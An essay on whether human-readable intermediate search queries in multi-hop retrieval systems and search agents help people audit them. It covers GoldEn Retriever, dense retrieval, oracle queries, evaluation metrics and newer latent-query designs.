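# Do readable search queries make multi-step retrieval systems easier for people to audit?

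## What is a multi-step retrieval system, and what would it mean to audit one?

A multi-step retrieval system answers a question by searching a collection of documents several times, and what it searches for later depends on what the earlier searches returned. Researchers also call this multi-hop retrieval, where a hop is one round of searching and reading. One example asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will turn into a feature film. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, used it to introduce GoldEn Retriever, a system that puts its searches in ordinary words. The answer is *Ready Player One*. (The future tense is a matter of age: the question rests on a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, and the film came out in March 2018.)

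Ernest Cline wrote *Armada*, and the Spielberg film can be found on his Wikipedia page, but the question doesn't mention his name. In a blog post about the system, Qi explained that it is hard to find this page with a single search because the words it shares with the question, such as "Steven Spielberg" and "film", also appear on a great many other pages.

Two searches can easily answer the question. The first looks for *Armada* and retrieves the novel's page, which gives Cline's name. The second is "Ernest Cline". GoldEn Retriever copies such queries from the question and the pages it has already retrieved. Each one is an intermediate query, and the ordered list of them is the query trace. The full trajectory is a longer record that also includes the search results, the pages opened and any reasoning text. Auditing the system means examining such a record to judge an answer, find where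 an error arose, or correct it.

### How a search engine matches a query to a page

GoldEn Retriever sends its queries to a keyword search engine that ranks pages with a formula called BM25. For a query Q and a document D, the score is

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, D) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(w, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) )

The sum runs over the words w of the query. f(w, D) is the number of times w occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length, and L is the average document length in the collection. IDF(w) is large for words that few documents contain, so a match on "Armada" adds far more to the score than a match on "film". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score drops for long documents.

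A person can check this kind of match by eye, since the query's words are either on the page or not. But pages can still rank in an unexpected order. Qi and colleagues indexed 5,233,329 Wikipedia introductions and found that, with a plain setup, the top ten results for "George W. Bush" included the page for his childhood home but not his own page. They fixed this by raising the scores of pages whose titles matched the query. Without the fix, someone reading the query trace would have seen nothing wrong with the query and had no reason to suspect that the search had failed.

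The main alternative to keywords is search by learned vectors. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, to turn a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The similarity of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training raises this similarity for passages that answer the question and lowers it for others. In their example, a person asks about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the useful passage has the word "villain". Keywords are little help there, but the vectors for the two phrases can be close together.

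On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the top twenty passages from vector search contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 did better, at 68.8% compared with 63.2% for vector search. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that this was partly because SQuAD's question writers could see the passage and reused its words.

A vector search can start from a query in plain English, but a person can no longer check the match, because they can't tell from 768 numbers which words led the search to return a page.

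### HotpotQA and recall

The *Armada* question comes from *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions designed to require more than one document. Yang, Qi and colleagues showed paid crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needed both. Usually the first article linked to the second, whose subject served as a bridge, as Cline does here. Other questions compare two things of the same kind, such as two bands. The workers could see the text as they wrote, as SQuAD's writers could, which probably favours keyword search.

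The missing name makes the right paragraphs much harder to find. Yang and colleagues tested a baseline system on F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored about 59 on bridge questions when it was given ten paragraphs that included the two it needed. When it had to search all of Wikipedia using the question as its only query, its score fell to about 30. On comparison questions, which usually name both things, the score fell only from 55 to 51.

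The two articles that a worker saw are the question's gold documents, the pages labeled as needed for the answer. The label is a little rough. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the harder questions by hand and judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer. They also set aside 18,089 training questions as mostly single-hop. For the *Armada* question, a page about the film might serve a human reader just as well as Cline's page, but a system gets no credit for finding it.

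Recall at n (R@n) scores a search by the share of gold documents that appear in its first n results. If the top ten results for the *Armada* question include the novel's page but not Cline's, R@10 is 50%. Qi and colleagues compared one search that returned ten pages with two searches that returned five each, and average recall was 62.38% with one search and 75.46% with two. Nearly all of the gain came from the document that was harder to find. The share of questions for which the system found the easier document rose only from 87.85% to 89.91%, while the share for which it found both rose from 36.91% to 61.01%.

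So the second query clearly helps the search. Whether it helps a person is a separate matter, and recall can't settle it.

### The claim about people

Qi and colleagues claimed several times, with varying strength, that their queries make the system easier for people to understand. They listed among the paper's contributions a way of generating queries that "guarantees interpretability in the multi-hop evidence gathering process". Later in the paper, after examining some of the queries, they wrote that these make the reasoning "more interpretable, and easier for a human to verify or intervene as needed". Qi's blog post calls the queries "very understandable" and adds that a person can step in at any time to correct the system.

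Here, "easier" means easier than auditing a system that never puts its queries into words. Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2019) described one such system in *Multi-step Retriever-Reader Interaction for Scalable Open-domain Question Answering*. Their system turns the question into a vector, retrieves the paragraphs with the most similar vectors and passes them to a reading component. A small network then combines the current query vector with the reading component's internal state to produce the next query vector. Das and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how much the extracted answer overlapped with the correct one. On the *Armada* question, the system would produce a long list of numbers instead of "Ernest Cline". Qi and colleagues objected that such a retriever "lacks explainability".

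On the narrow point they are right, since nobody can read a list like that. But I think the contrast flatters written queries somewhat.

The vector system retrieves paragraphs in English, and Das and colleagues used them to explain one of its successes. The first paragraph did not answer a question about a disease, but it gave another name for the disease, and the next search found a paragraph with the answer. An auditor can follow these steps without seeing any query. Written queries also record what the system was looking for, which is probably most useful when the search returned something else.

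The other support in 2019 came from examples that Qi and colleagues drew at random from HotpotQA's development set. They compared the system's queries with oracle queries, which they had built knowing the gold documents. Most of the queries that did not match exactly differed only slightly, and where the difference was larger, the researchers could often identify the fault. This is evidence that readers can make sense of the queries, but the test was generous because these readers had designed the system and could see the oracle query beside each one they judged. Someone asking about the Spielberg film has neither advantage. Qi and colleagues reported no user study, so they did not measure how often people catch wrong answers with and without the queries.

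They did report an explainability score of 64.24, compared with 40.69 for the HotpotQA baseline. That score compares the sentences a system marks as evidence with those that crowd workers marked. It doesn't measure how readable the queries are, so a system with unreadable queries could score equally well.

The idea spread anyway. In *Retrieving and Reading*, a survey of the field, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) described written queries as "easily understandable and controllable to humans". They said vector queries lack interpretability but are not limited by a vocabulary. They offered this as a general comparison and cited no test of it with people.

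People now have similar hopes for search agents, which are language models that decide when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes the list of search queries as "useful for debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process". OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* describes a fuller record, with reasoning steps and code as well as searches, which developers can use to analyse how the system produced an answer.

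### What the claim needs

Readable queries make a system easier to audit only if five conditions hold, and a system can meet some of them without meeting the others.

The queries have to be legible, meaning that a person can read and understand them. "Ernest Cline" is legible, but a person who sees that query without the page on *Armada* may not know why the system searched for it.

They also have to be faithful, which means that they match what actually determined the output. GoldEn Retriever's design ensures much of this. Its last component either copies the answer from the retrieved paragraphs or chooses yes or no, so *Ready Player One* has to come from a page that one of the queries retrieved. A modern language model also has parametric knowledge, facts from training that it can use without searching. It could search for "Ernest Cline" but produce the same title from memory without using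 the results, and the query trace would look the same.

An auditor can find an error from the queries only if it shows in them. Suppose the system answers *Armada*, an understandable mistake because Universal bought the film rights to that novel. The two queries would be the same as before, and both would be good. The error would be in how the system read the results, which a query trace doesn't record.

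Even when an error is visible, someone has to notice it. If the second query named the wrong science fiction writer, a person who knew *Armada* would spot the problem at once, but that person would have less need to ask the question.

Finally, people have to be able to repair the error by changing the query. They replace the wrong name with "Ernest Cline", and the system continues from there and returns the right title. This depends on faithfulness, because a better query won't change the answer if it came from memory.

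How much each of these matters depends on the auditor's goal. Judging an answer means deciding whether to believe it, which is roughly what "verify" meant in 2019. The auditor could skip the queries and open Cline's page instead, so a fair test would give one group the answer and its sources, give another group the queries as well, and count how often each group accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

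Locating an error is more often a developer's job. The developer may already know that the answer is wrong and want to find out whether the cause was a bad query, a search engine that ranked the right page too low, or a misreading. A query trace could be very useful for this and still do little for an ordinary user, who doesn't already know the right answer.

To correct an error ("intervene" in the 2019 paper), a person needs a system that accepts an edited query and continues from it. The measures of success are whether the final answer is right and how much effort it takes compared with searching by hand. On short questions, it is hard for the system to save effort, because anyone who can see that the second query should have been "Ernest Cline" can find the answer with one search of their own.

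## How does a system write its next query, and what does the query reveal?

GoldEn Retriever uses a neural network to copy its next query from the question and the pages found so far. The network selects a span, which is an unbroken stretch of words. Qi and colleagues adapted it from a reading-comprehension model, which normally finds the answer to a question in a passage, and trained it instead to find the words most likely to retrieve the next page. Copying keeps the task manageable because a passage contains far fewer spans than there are possible queries.

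The query at hop k is

q_k = G_k(q, C_k)

where q is the question, C_k is the context (all the text the system has at that point) and G_k is the query generator. Each hop has its own generator. At the first hop the context is just the question, so C₁ = q. The search engine then returns its top n documents for the query, written IR_n(q_k), and the system adds them to the context:

C_{k+1} = C_k ⋈ IR_n(q_k)

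The symbol ⋈ means joining the texts end to end. Qi and colleagues set n to 5 and always ran two hops, since every HotpotQA question needs two documents. The system can't stop early or run a third hop. After the second hop, a separate reading model produces the answer from the question and the ten documents.

### One question, two hops

One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Qi and colleagues give two oracle queries for it, the queries they trained the generators to reproduce.

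At the first hop, the query "Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell" has to be a piece of the question, because the context contains nothing else. If the search works, the five results include the film's page, which names Shirley Temple as the actress. At the second hop, the generator can copy from those five pages as well as from the question, and the query is "Shirley Temple". This should retrieve her page, which lists her government posts, and the reading model takes the answer from there.

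The second query includes the name "Shirley Temple", which isn't in the question. As Qi points out, the system could only find this name by searching. The system must copy every query word for word from the question or a page it has already retrieved, so an auditor can trace the name by looking for it in the first five pages.

Another of their questions is whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. The queries are "Giuseppe Verdi" and "Ambroise Thomas", and both names are in the question, so the second search didn't need the first. An auditor needs to see the question alongside the queries to notice this, because a list of names looks much the same whether or not the second search depended on the first.

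### Rerunning a search

GoldEn Retriever's search engine receives only the query, not the question or the state of the network that wrote the query. An auditor therefore knows exactly what the system searched for and can send the same words to the same engine and get the same pages.

Reading the query is useful for locating an error. Suppose Temple's page is missing from the second set of results. The search engine is at fault if the query was "Shirley Temple", but the generator is at fault if the query was the name of another actress.

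To reproduce a search, an auditor needs the same engine, with the same copy of Wikipedia and the same ranking rules, and the query doesn't include any of these. Qi and colleagues, for example, changed the ranking in two ways. They first multiplied the score of any title match by 1.25. Then they searched at least 50 candidate pages for titles that were identical to the query or contained within it, multiplied those pages' scores by a further 1.05 to 1.5 depending on how close the match was, and reranked the list. This second step fixed the search for "George W. Bush".

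Two tests used the same queries, which were the original questions. The top ten results included the harder of the two gold documents for 29.55% of questions with neither change and 36.91% with both. An auditor who pasted a query into an ordinary BM25 engine could easily get different pages from those the system read, and might then blame the query for a problem the system never had.

### What the query leaves out

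The generator scores the possible places for a span to start and end, then selects the best pair without producing a reason, so the query doesn't show why the network chose those words.

The system may have written the query "Shirley Temple" because it worked out who played Corliss Archer, as a person reading the query would naturally assume. But the network also receives labels that mark which words are names, so it may simply have learned that the star of a film is often a good next query. Both explanations fit the query here. An auditor could tell them apart only if the question were about an actress with a small part, because the two methods would then produce different queries.

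As with the wrong answer *Armada*, the queries don't show how the reading model used the documents. Temple was US ambassador to Ghana, ambassador to Czechoslovakia, and chief of protocol, so the model has to pick one post. It scores possible answers in all ten documents and outputs the highest-scoring one. The sentences that GoldEn Retriever marks as evidence are a better clue to this step than its queries.

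### Queries as vectors

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, described another system that, like the one from Das and colleagues, searches with vectors instead of written queries. It feeds the question and the passages retrieved so far into a neural network, which turns them into a single vector:

**q**_t = g(q, p₁, …, p_{t−1})

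The same network has already turned every passage in the collection into a vector, and the system scores each passage by the dot product of its vector with **q**_t. It keeps several promising chains of passages as it searches and ranks them by total score.

Xiong and colleagues' system ranked the gold pair of passages first for 65.9% of HotpotQA questions. GoldEn Retriever found both gold documents for 61.01% of questions, even though it could retrieve ten documents for each. Some of the difference probably comes from RoBERTa, the pretrained language model in Xiong and colleagues' system. GoldEn Retriever used no comparable model.

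An auditor can follow a successful run without seeing a query, as with the system from Das and colleagues. For the Corliss Archer question, the record would be the film's page, then Temple's. The query "Shirley Temple" would add almost nothing, because it is the title of the second page. The chain of passages is in one respect more informative than GoldEn Retriever's record, because it identifies one passage per hop, while GoldEn Retriever adds five documents to its context without indicating which of them mattered.

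Xiong and colleagues' error analysis suggests that people can check a system's retrieval from the passages alone. They examined 50 bridge questions for which the system's final choice didn't match the gold pair. In half of these cases, they judged that the chosen passages were also a valid route to the answer. They needed no written queries, although they were experts on the system.

A written query is much more useful to an auditor when the search fails. If the second passage is about the wrong actress, an auditor of the vector system can't tell whether the vector represented the wrong person or represented Temple but was matched to the wrong passage. With a written query, identifying the person and finding the passage are separate steps, and the auditor can check the first by reading the query.

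Readable queries don't seem to make vector search itself any better. Xiong and colleagues took 100 bridge questions that people had already split into two simpler ones. One bridge question asked for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter. Its first simple question asked for the pub's name, and the researchers put the correct name, the Queen Victoria, into the second. They gave the simple questions to a vector search system designed for single searches and compared it with their own system, which used no written sub-questions. The single-search system's recall was 64.7% in the top ten results and 67.6% in the top twenty, compared with 63.7% and 70.6% for their own system.

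These differences are small for a sample of 100 questions, and the two systems had different training. Still, the simple questions gained little from the advantage of a correct intermediate answer. Xiong and colleagues suspected that when a question is split, the search for one half loses helpful words from the other. If so, the short queries that people find easiest to read may leave out information that a search engine could use.

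Researchers can also translate vectors back into words, at least partly. *What Are You Token About? (2022)* passes a query vector through the part of a language model that normally predicts missing words, to get a weight for each word in the model's vocabulary. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding (2024)* uses Vec2Text, which generates a text, then repeatedly corrects it by comparing its vector with the original. But the recovered words are a reconstruction that the search engine never received, so they can't show an auditor exactly what the system searched for.

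### From copied spans to free text

Later systems that kept written queries gradually dropped the rule about copying. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, let their system, IRRR, pick words that aren't next to each other. In their example, IRRR searches for "Ingerophrynus gollum", a species of toad, then for "Lord of the Rings", and ends with the number of copies sold. Adjusting the system to include more words in its queries improved retrieval. They again said that a user could easily understand the system and intervene.

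The system in *EfficientRAG* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also selects words, but its queries can read like ordinary questions. In one example, the original question is about the size of the shopping mall where the radio station KGOT has its studios. The first search finds that the studios are in the Dimond Center, and the next query is "How large is Dimond Center?" A person can understand this query without having seen the original question, unlike the query "Shirley Temple".

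Large language models made it possible to write queries freely. Self-Ask, a 2022 method, prompts a model to break a question into sub-questions and uses Google to answer them. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, in which the model reasons one sentence at a time and each new sentence becomes the next query. For example, to answer where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the system first has to establish that the manufacturer is Mack Rides. It writes a sentence saying so and searches with that sentence.

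A query that a language model writes as a sentence reveals more than a name does, because it contains a claim that an auditor can check. But unlike a span copied from the question or a retrieved page, the sentence may draw on the model's parametric knowledge, so the auditor no longer knows where the claim came from.

IRCoT's queries are also less closely connected to the answer than they seem. IRCoT could take its answer from the reasoning that guided the searches, but it gets better results when a separate step reads the retrieved paragraphs and produces the answer. With GPT-3, that step writes a new chain of reasoning, so the query trace explains the searches but omits the reasoning used to answer the question.

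The system in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) separates its reasoning from its queries. It writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. A search action contains only the name of a Wikipedia page, and the system explains what it is looking for and why in the thought before it. Yao and colleagues said people could inspect these thoughts to understand the basis of the model's actions.

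The thoughts fill the gap that GoldEn Retriever left, provided they are the real reasons. Some caution is needed here, because the model could evidently do most of this work without writing its reasons down. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the prompts, the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA fell only from 27.4% to 25.7%.

Today's search agents mostly follow the same cycle. Some still use keyword search. For example, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini (2026)* describes an agent that sends its queries to a BM25 engine, as GoldEn Retriever did. Others write readable queries but match them to documents with vectors.

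The search method matters a great deal. In *ReSCORE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write the queries and tried three ways of searching with them. On 2WikiMHQA, another multi-step dataset, the F1 score was 52.2 with BM25, 41.6 with a ready-made vector system and 59.7 with the same vector system after they trained it for the task. The model wrote its queries the same way each time, so an auditor who read only the queries would have little idea why the results differed.

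### When the search engine receives more than the query

In all these systems with written queries, the search engine still works from the query alone. Several systems from 2026 change that.

*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". The words are legible, but few people could tell from them what the agent was looking for. An ordinary vector search treated it as a search about video game studios. The agent's reasoning just before the search was much clearer. The agent was looking for a Grammy-winning composer who had produced a piece of music in the back room of a small studio, and it guessed that the genre was progressive house.

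Chen and colleagues trained a search system to take this reasoning as input along with the query. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that can take more than 20 searches, an agent using this system answered 68% correctly. The same agent answered 52% correctly with a conventional vector system twice the size and 37% with BM25. The agent also needed fewer searches with Chen and colleagues' system.

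The query trace is therefore no longer a complete record of what the engine received, and an auditor who resends the query without the reasoning could get quite different pages. The guess about progressive house came from the model's parametric knowledge and influenced the search without appearing in the query. This guess was correct, but a wrong one would also be missing from the trace. An auditor who has the full trajectory can still see the guess and rerun the search with the reasoning included.

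According to Chen and colleagues, *Agentic-R (2026)* puts the user's original question in front of each query. *ITER (2026)* adds the main question, the earlier queries and the reasoning that came before the search. A developer can record all of this because it is text.

*One Model Is Enough* (2026) proposes a design that is harder to audit. The agent writes a query in words, but the search uses the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while writing. These vectors also carry information from the rest of the conversation. A log would show the readable query but not the vectors that the search engine received.

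*LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) removes the written query. Its agent produces its reasoning and queries directly as vectors instead of writing them out word by word. Across seven datasets, it gave the exact answer 43.46% of the time, compared with 42.47% for Search-R1, the text-based agent it learned from. Skipping the written text cut the average time per question from 5.4 seconds to 0.6, though a well-optimised version of Search-R1 took 1.5 seconds.

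Zheng and Worring acknowledged that this makes the system less transparent. They argued that retrieved documents are often long and repetitive, so checking an answer takes longer without written steps to follow. This plausibly explains what queries add to the documents, although they didn't test it with people. Their solution is an optional decoder that turns the vectors back into words, which raises the average time to about 2 seconds.

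The decoder learned to reproduce the queries that Search-R1 wrote. But LatentRAG retrieved about 59% of the documents that Search-R1 did, so an auditor who searched with a decoded query might well get different pages from the ones LatentRAG retrieved.

Written queries may be unsuitable for some searches. Chen, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval*, studied searches through collections of photographs, where the clue to the next picture might be an unusual symbol or an object that a caption leaves out. Their system uses vectors to move from image to image, without written queries, and returns the whole chain. It raised retrieval success from under 5% to 76.3%. A person can still look at the chain of images, much as an auditor can read the chain of passages from Xiong and colleagues' system.

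### What current products show

Google's and OpenAI's documentation describes records that include the actual queries, but these records go to developers who build software on the models. Users of that software see only what the developers choose to pass on, which could be the full list of queries, a summary or just the sources cited in the answer.

Someone who sees only the sources is slightly worse off than an auditor of a vector system, who can read every document the search returned. Even the full list of queries is less useful to an auditor than GoldEn Retriever's was. The web changes daily and the company controls the ranking, so an outsider can't reliably repeat the searches.

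## How are generated queries checked against oracle queries?

HotpotQA gives the two gold documents for each question but no search queries for finding them. Qi and colleagues needed example queries to train GoldEn Retriever, so they wrote a program that works backwards from the gold documents to produce oracle queries. They first used these as training targets, then compared them with the queries that the trained system generated.

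The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which the system would try queries and learn from the ones that worked. Qi and colleagues rejected this as inefficient and unstable, especially at the second hop, where the text the system can copy from depends on what the first query returned.

### Building an oracle query

The text a system already has usually shares some words with the page it needs next, and the method relies on this overlap. For the *Armada* question, the shared words are the novel's title at the first hop and Ernest Cline's name at the second.

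To find them, the program compares the context with the gold document's title and with its opening paragraph. It puts everything in lower case, ignores very common words such as "the" and "on", and applies three rules:

- The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Other words may come in between.
- The longest common substring is the same, except that it allows no gaps.
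- Overlap merging looks for stretches of the context in which a high proportion of the words also appear in the gold document.

In an example from Qi and colleagues, the context contains "the GOLDEN Retriever model on HOTPOTQA" and the gold document contains "GOLDEN Retriever on the HOTPOTQA dataset". Without the common words, these become "golden retriever model hotpotqa" and "golden retriever hotpotqa dataset". The longest common subsequence is "golden retriever hotpotqa", which skips over "model". The longest common substring is "golden retriever", because "model" comes next in the context but not in the document. For overlap merging, three of the four words in the context's phrase (75%) also appear in the document.

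The query has to be a single span, so the program takes the stretch of the original context that covers all the shared words. For the subsequence, this is "GOLDEN Retriever model on HOTPOTQA", which includes the word "model" even though the gold document's phrase doesn't. The substring rule gives the shorter candidate "GOLDEN Retriever".

The program then sends every candidate to the search engine and keeps the one that ranks the gold document best. If several candidates put that document in the top five, the program chooses between them using other criteria, such as query length. No step checks whether a person would find the query sensible.

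The results often look sensible anyway. In one example, the task is to find how many countries a corporation operates in, given that Scott Parkin has criticised both it and ExxonMobil. The oracle queries are "Scott Parkin" and "Halliburton", which is roughly what a person would type.

### How good are the oracle queries?

Qi and colleagues compared the oracle queries with a single search for the original question. Both methods returned ten pages, either five for each of the two oracle queries or ten for the question. The oracle queries raised recall by 6.68 percentage points for the easier gold document and by 49.09 points for the harder one.

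The oracle queries therefore reach about 94.5% for the easier document and 86.0% for the harder one. GoldEn Retriever's own queries reached 61.01% for the harder document, so they achieved about half of the oracle queries' improvement.

The oracle queries still missed the harder document for about one question in seven, so the word "oracle" somewhat overstates how good they are. Each is only the best of a handful of candidates on one search engine, and a different candidate might work best on another.

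For IRRR, their later system, Qi and colleagues built a stronger oracle that can combine several separate pieces of text. If the context and the gold document share N pieces, there are 2^N possible combinations, which is too many to try. The program instead estimates how important each piece s is for finding the gold document t:

Imp(s) = Rank(t, all pieces except s) − Rank(t, s alone)

If the gold document ranks 40th when the query leaves out "Shirley Temple" and 2nd when the query is only that name, the name's importance is 38. The program adds pieces to the query in order of importance until the gold document's rank stops improving.

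These oracle queries found more of HotpotQA's gold documents than GoldEn Retriever's did, but the queries that IRRR learned from them can read like lists of words. For the question about the toad, one query is "Ingerophrynus gollum book sold copies J. R. R. Tolkien". The next one adds "Lord of the Rings" but also the stray word "true", apparently because a page described the animal as a "true toad". A person can still guess what the query was meant to find, but "Lord of the Rings" alone would have been clearer, and recall doesn't measure this difference in clarity.

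### How close do the generated queries come?

Qi and colleagues scored the query generator for each hop against the oracle queries:

| Generator | Exact match | F1 | R@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 51.40 | 78.75 | 85.86 |
| Hop 2 | 52.29 | 63.07 | 64.83 |

Exact match is the percentage of generated queries that are identical to the oracle query. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the generated query + words in the oracle query)

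R@5 is recall in the first five results for that hop's gold document, whatever the wording of the query.

A question about a voice actress shows how the measures can disagree. The generator wrote "voice actress in the animated film Alpha and Omega", while the oracle query was "animated film Alpha and Omega voice". The generated query scores zero on exact match. All six words of the oracle query are among its nine words, so its F1 is 2 × 6 / (9 + 6), or 80%. It loses points on both measures, even though it is easier to read than the oracle query and Qi and colleagues considered queries like it more natural and informative.

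The two generators match the oracle about equally often, but when they don't match, the second generator's queries are further from the oracle's. An exact match has an F1 of 100, so the queries that don't match must average about 56 at hop 1 and 23 at hop 2. The first generator's mismatched queries usually share many words with the oracle's, while the second's often contain something else entirely, such as the wrong name. The second generator's task is harder because it also has five retrieved pages to choose from.

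R@5 shows how much these differences matter. At hop 1, the search found the right page for 85.86% of questions, although only 51.40% of the generated queries matched the oracle query. So at least seven in ten of the queries that didn't match, or at least 34% of all queries, still found the page. At hop 2, the share of non-matching queries that found the page could be as low as one in four.

A mismatch at hop 1 is therefore only weak evidence of an error. A mismatch at hop 2 is stronger evidence, but an auditor would still do better to check the search results before blaming the query.

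### What happens when the oracle writes the queries?

Agreement with the oracle doesn't show how much bad queries damage the final answer. To measure that, Qi and colleagues replaced the generated queries with oracle queries and left the rest of the system alone:

| Queries used | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generated | 49.79 | 64.58 | 40.21 |
| Oracle at hop 1 only | 52.53 | 68.06 | 42.68 |
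| Oracle at both hops | 62.32 | 77.00 | 52.18 |

Answer F1 scores the answer, and evidence F1 scores the sentences that the system marks as support. Joint F1 combines the two, so a system does well only if it gets both right.

Replacing the first generated query with its oracle query raised joint F1 by 2.47 points, and replacing the second raised it by another 9.50, nearly four fifths of the total gain. The first replacement also gave the second generator better pages to copy from, but this made little difference, so most of the loss due to queries must come from the second generator's own choices. A developer who suspects a bad query should check the second one first.

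No run used the oracle at hop 2 only, so the test doesn't show how much a perfect second query would help after a poor first one.

Even with both oracle queries, joint F1 was only 52.18 out of 100. The generators can't be responsible for the missing points, because they wrote none of these queries. Retrieval explains some of the loss, since the oracle queries miss the harder document for about 14% of questions. But even if the system had scored zero on all of those questions, they would account for at most 14 of the 38 points missing from answer F1. At least 24 points must come from questions for which the reading model had both gold documents and still gave an answer that didn't fully match.

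An auditor who read only the queries would find nothing wrong in those cases, and better queries wouldn't fix them.

For more recent agents, finding the right pages has been the bigger problem. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when given all the documents it needed, but only 14.58% when it had to search for them with BM25. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports a gain of more than 55 points from similarly replacing search results with the needed documents.

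But this test supplies the pages and skips the search, so it can't show whether the query or the search engine is at fault. The engine clearly mattered, since GPT-4.1's score rose to 35.42% when a vector search system replaced BM25. Qi and colleagues' test is more useful for judging queries because it kept the engine the same.

### The oracle knows too much

One HotpotQA question asks which song the group consisting of Jeffrey Jey, Maurizio Lobina and Gabry Ponte released on 15 January 1999. The group is Eiffel 65. GoldEn Retriever's second query was the clumsy "Gabry Ponte and released on 15 January 1999". The oracle query was "Blue (Da Ba Dee)", the answer to the question.

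The program could choose this title because it knew which page it had to reach. A searcher who had just read the page about Eiffel 65 would not know which page to look for, since that page also mentions other songs. Qi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that a person would probably search for "Eiffel 65 song released 15 January 1999".

Their suggestion is the best query of the three, but its F1 would be zero because it shares no words with the oracle query. GoldEn Retriever couldn't have generated it, because the query combines the group's name from a retrieved page with the date from the question, and no single span contains both.

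This affects auditing as well as scoring. The person's query includes the date, so an auditor can see what the search was meant to establish. The query "Blue (Da Ba Dee)" doesn't show why the system chose that song over the others. A generator that learns to imitate such queries learns to guess an answer and look it up. The guess may be right, and the song's page may well confirm the date, but the trace is less informative even though the query matches the oracle perfectly.

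It isn't clear how often this happens. The queries "Halliburton" and "Shirley Temple" also come from a program that had access to the target documents, but a careful reader could have chosen them without that access.

Agreement with the oracle measures skill at retrieval, not whether people understand the queries or whether the queries help them catch mistakes. A string of odd words that ranked the right page first would be a good oracle query, and a system that reproduced it would get the top score.

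### Would human queries make a better standard?

Qi and colleagues noted in 2020 that question-answering datasets didn't include queries written by people, which could have been compared with the system's, so they had to derive their own.

Researchers in conversational search do have oracle queries. A follow-up question like "When did she write it?" is useless to a search engine, so people rewrite it to make sense on its own. These rewrites are readable but not always the best queries for finding pages.

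*CONQRR* (2021) describes a system that learned to rewrite questions from the search results its rewrites produced. In 50 reviewed cases where the system's rewrite ranked the right passage higher than the human rewrite did, 70% of the system's rewrites contained additional correct information. In one case, a rewrite with part of a book's title and the author's name, John Stossel, worked better than the human rewrite with the full title.

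Later studies also found that machine-written rewrites can outperform human ones. In *Enhancing Conversational Search* (2023), a language model's rewrites did better than human rewrites in about 36% of cases and worse in about 27%. A model trained to imitate human rewrites did better than them in only 12.6% of cases. In *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025), one model performed 7% better on average when trained on machine-written rewrites than when trained on human ones.

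So a system that copied human queries faithfully would probably search less well. Human queries might still be a good standard for readability, but these experiments scored the search results, so they don't show whether that's true. They also tested single searches in a conversation, which don't require working out a chain of steps.

### Reference standards for search agents

Search agents write their queries freely, and two good agents may word the same search quite differently. Lee and colleagues pointed out that labeling the right documents for every query is also expensive, because the queries change with the language model.

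In *StepSearch*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also compared generated queries with reference queries, but less strictly. They used GPT-4o to write several reference queries for each sub-question of a multi-step question, and kept only those that returned valid results from at least half of the search engines they tried. During training, the agent's score for a sub-question was the highest F1 between any of its queries and any of the references. The agent could therefore search in a different order or make extra searches without lowering its score.

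Rewarding this agreement had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their larger model, its answer F1 rose from 49.3 to 52.8 on HotpotQA and from 45.0 to 46.8 on 2WikiMHQA. It fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on MuSiQue, the dataset that the reference queries came from, and from 57.3 to 54.2 on the small Bamboogle dataset. Matching the reference wording seems only loosely connected to answering correctly.

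Most newer standards ignore the wording and score what the searches found. Lee and colleagues used cumulative recall:

MHR_i@k = |D* ∩ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ D_i)| / |D*|

Here D* is the set of gold documents, and D₁ to D_i are the sets of k documents the system retrieved at hops 1 to i. The score is the share of gold documents found by hop i, whichever query found them.

This requires a good list of documents. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the questions and their answers and asked it to find supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The final list averages 6.1 documents per question. This method also involves hindsight, but the hindsight affects which pages are chosen, not how the agent finds them.

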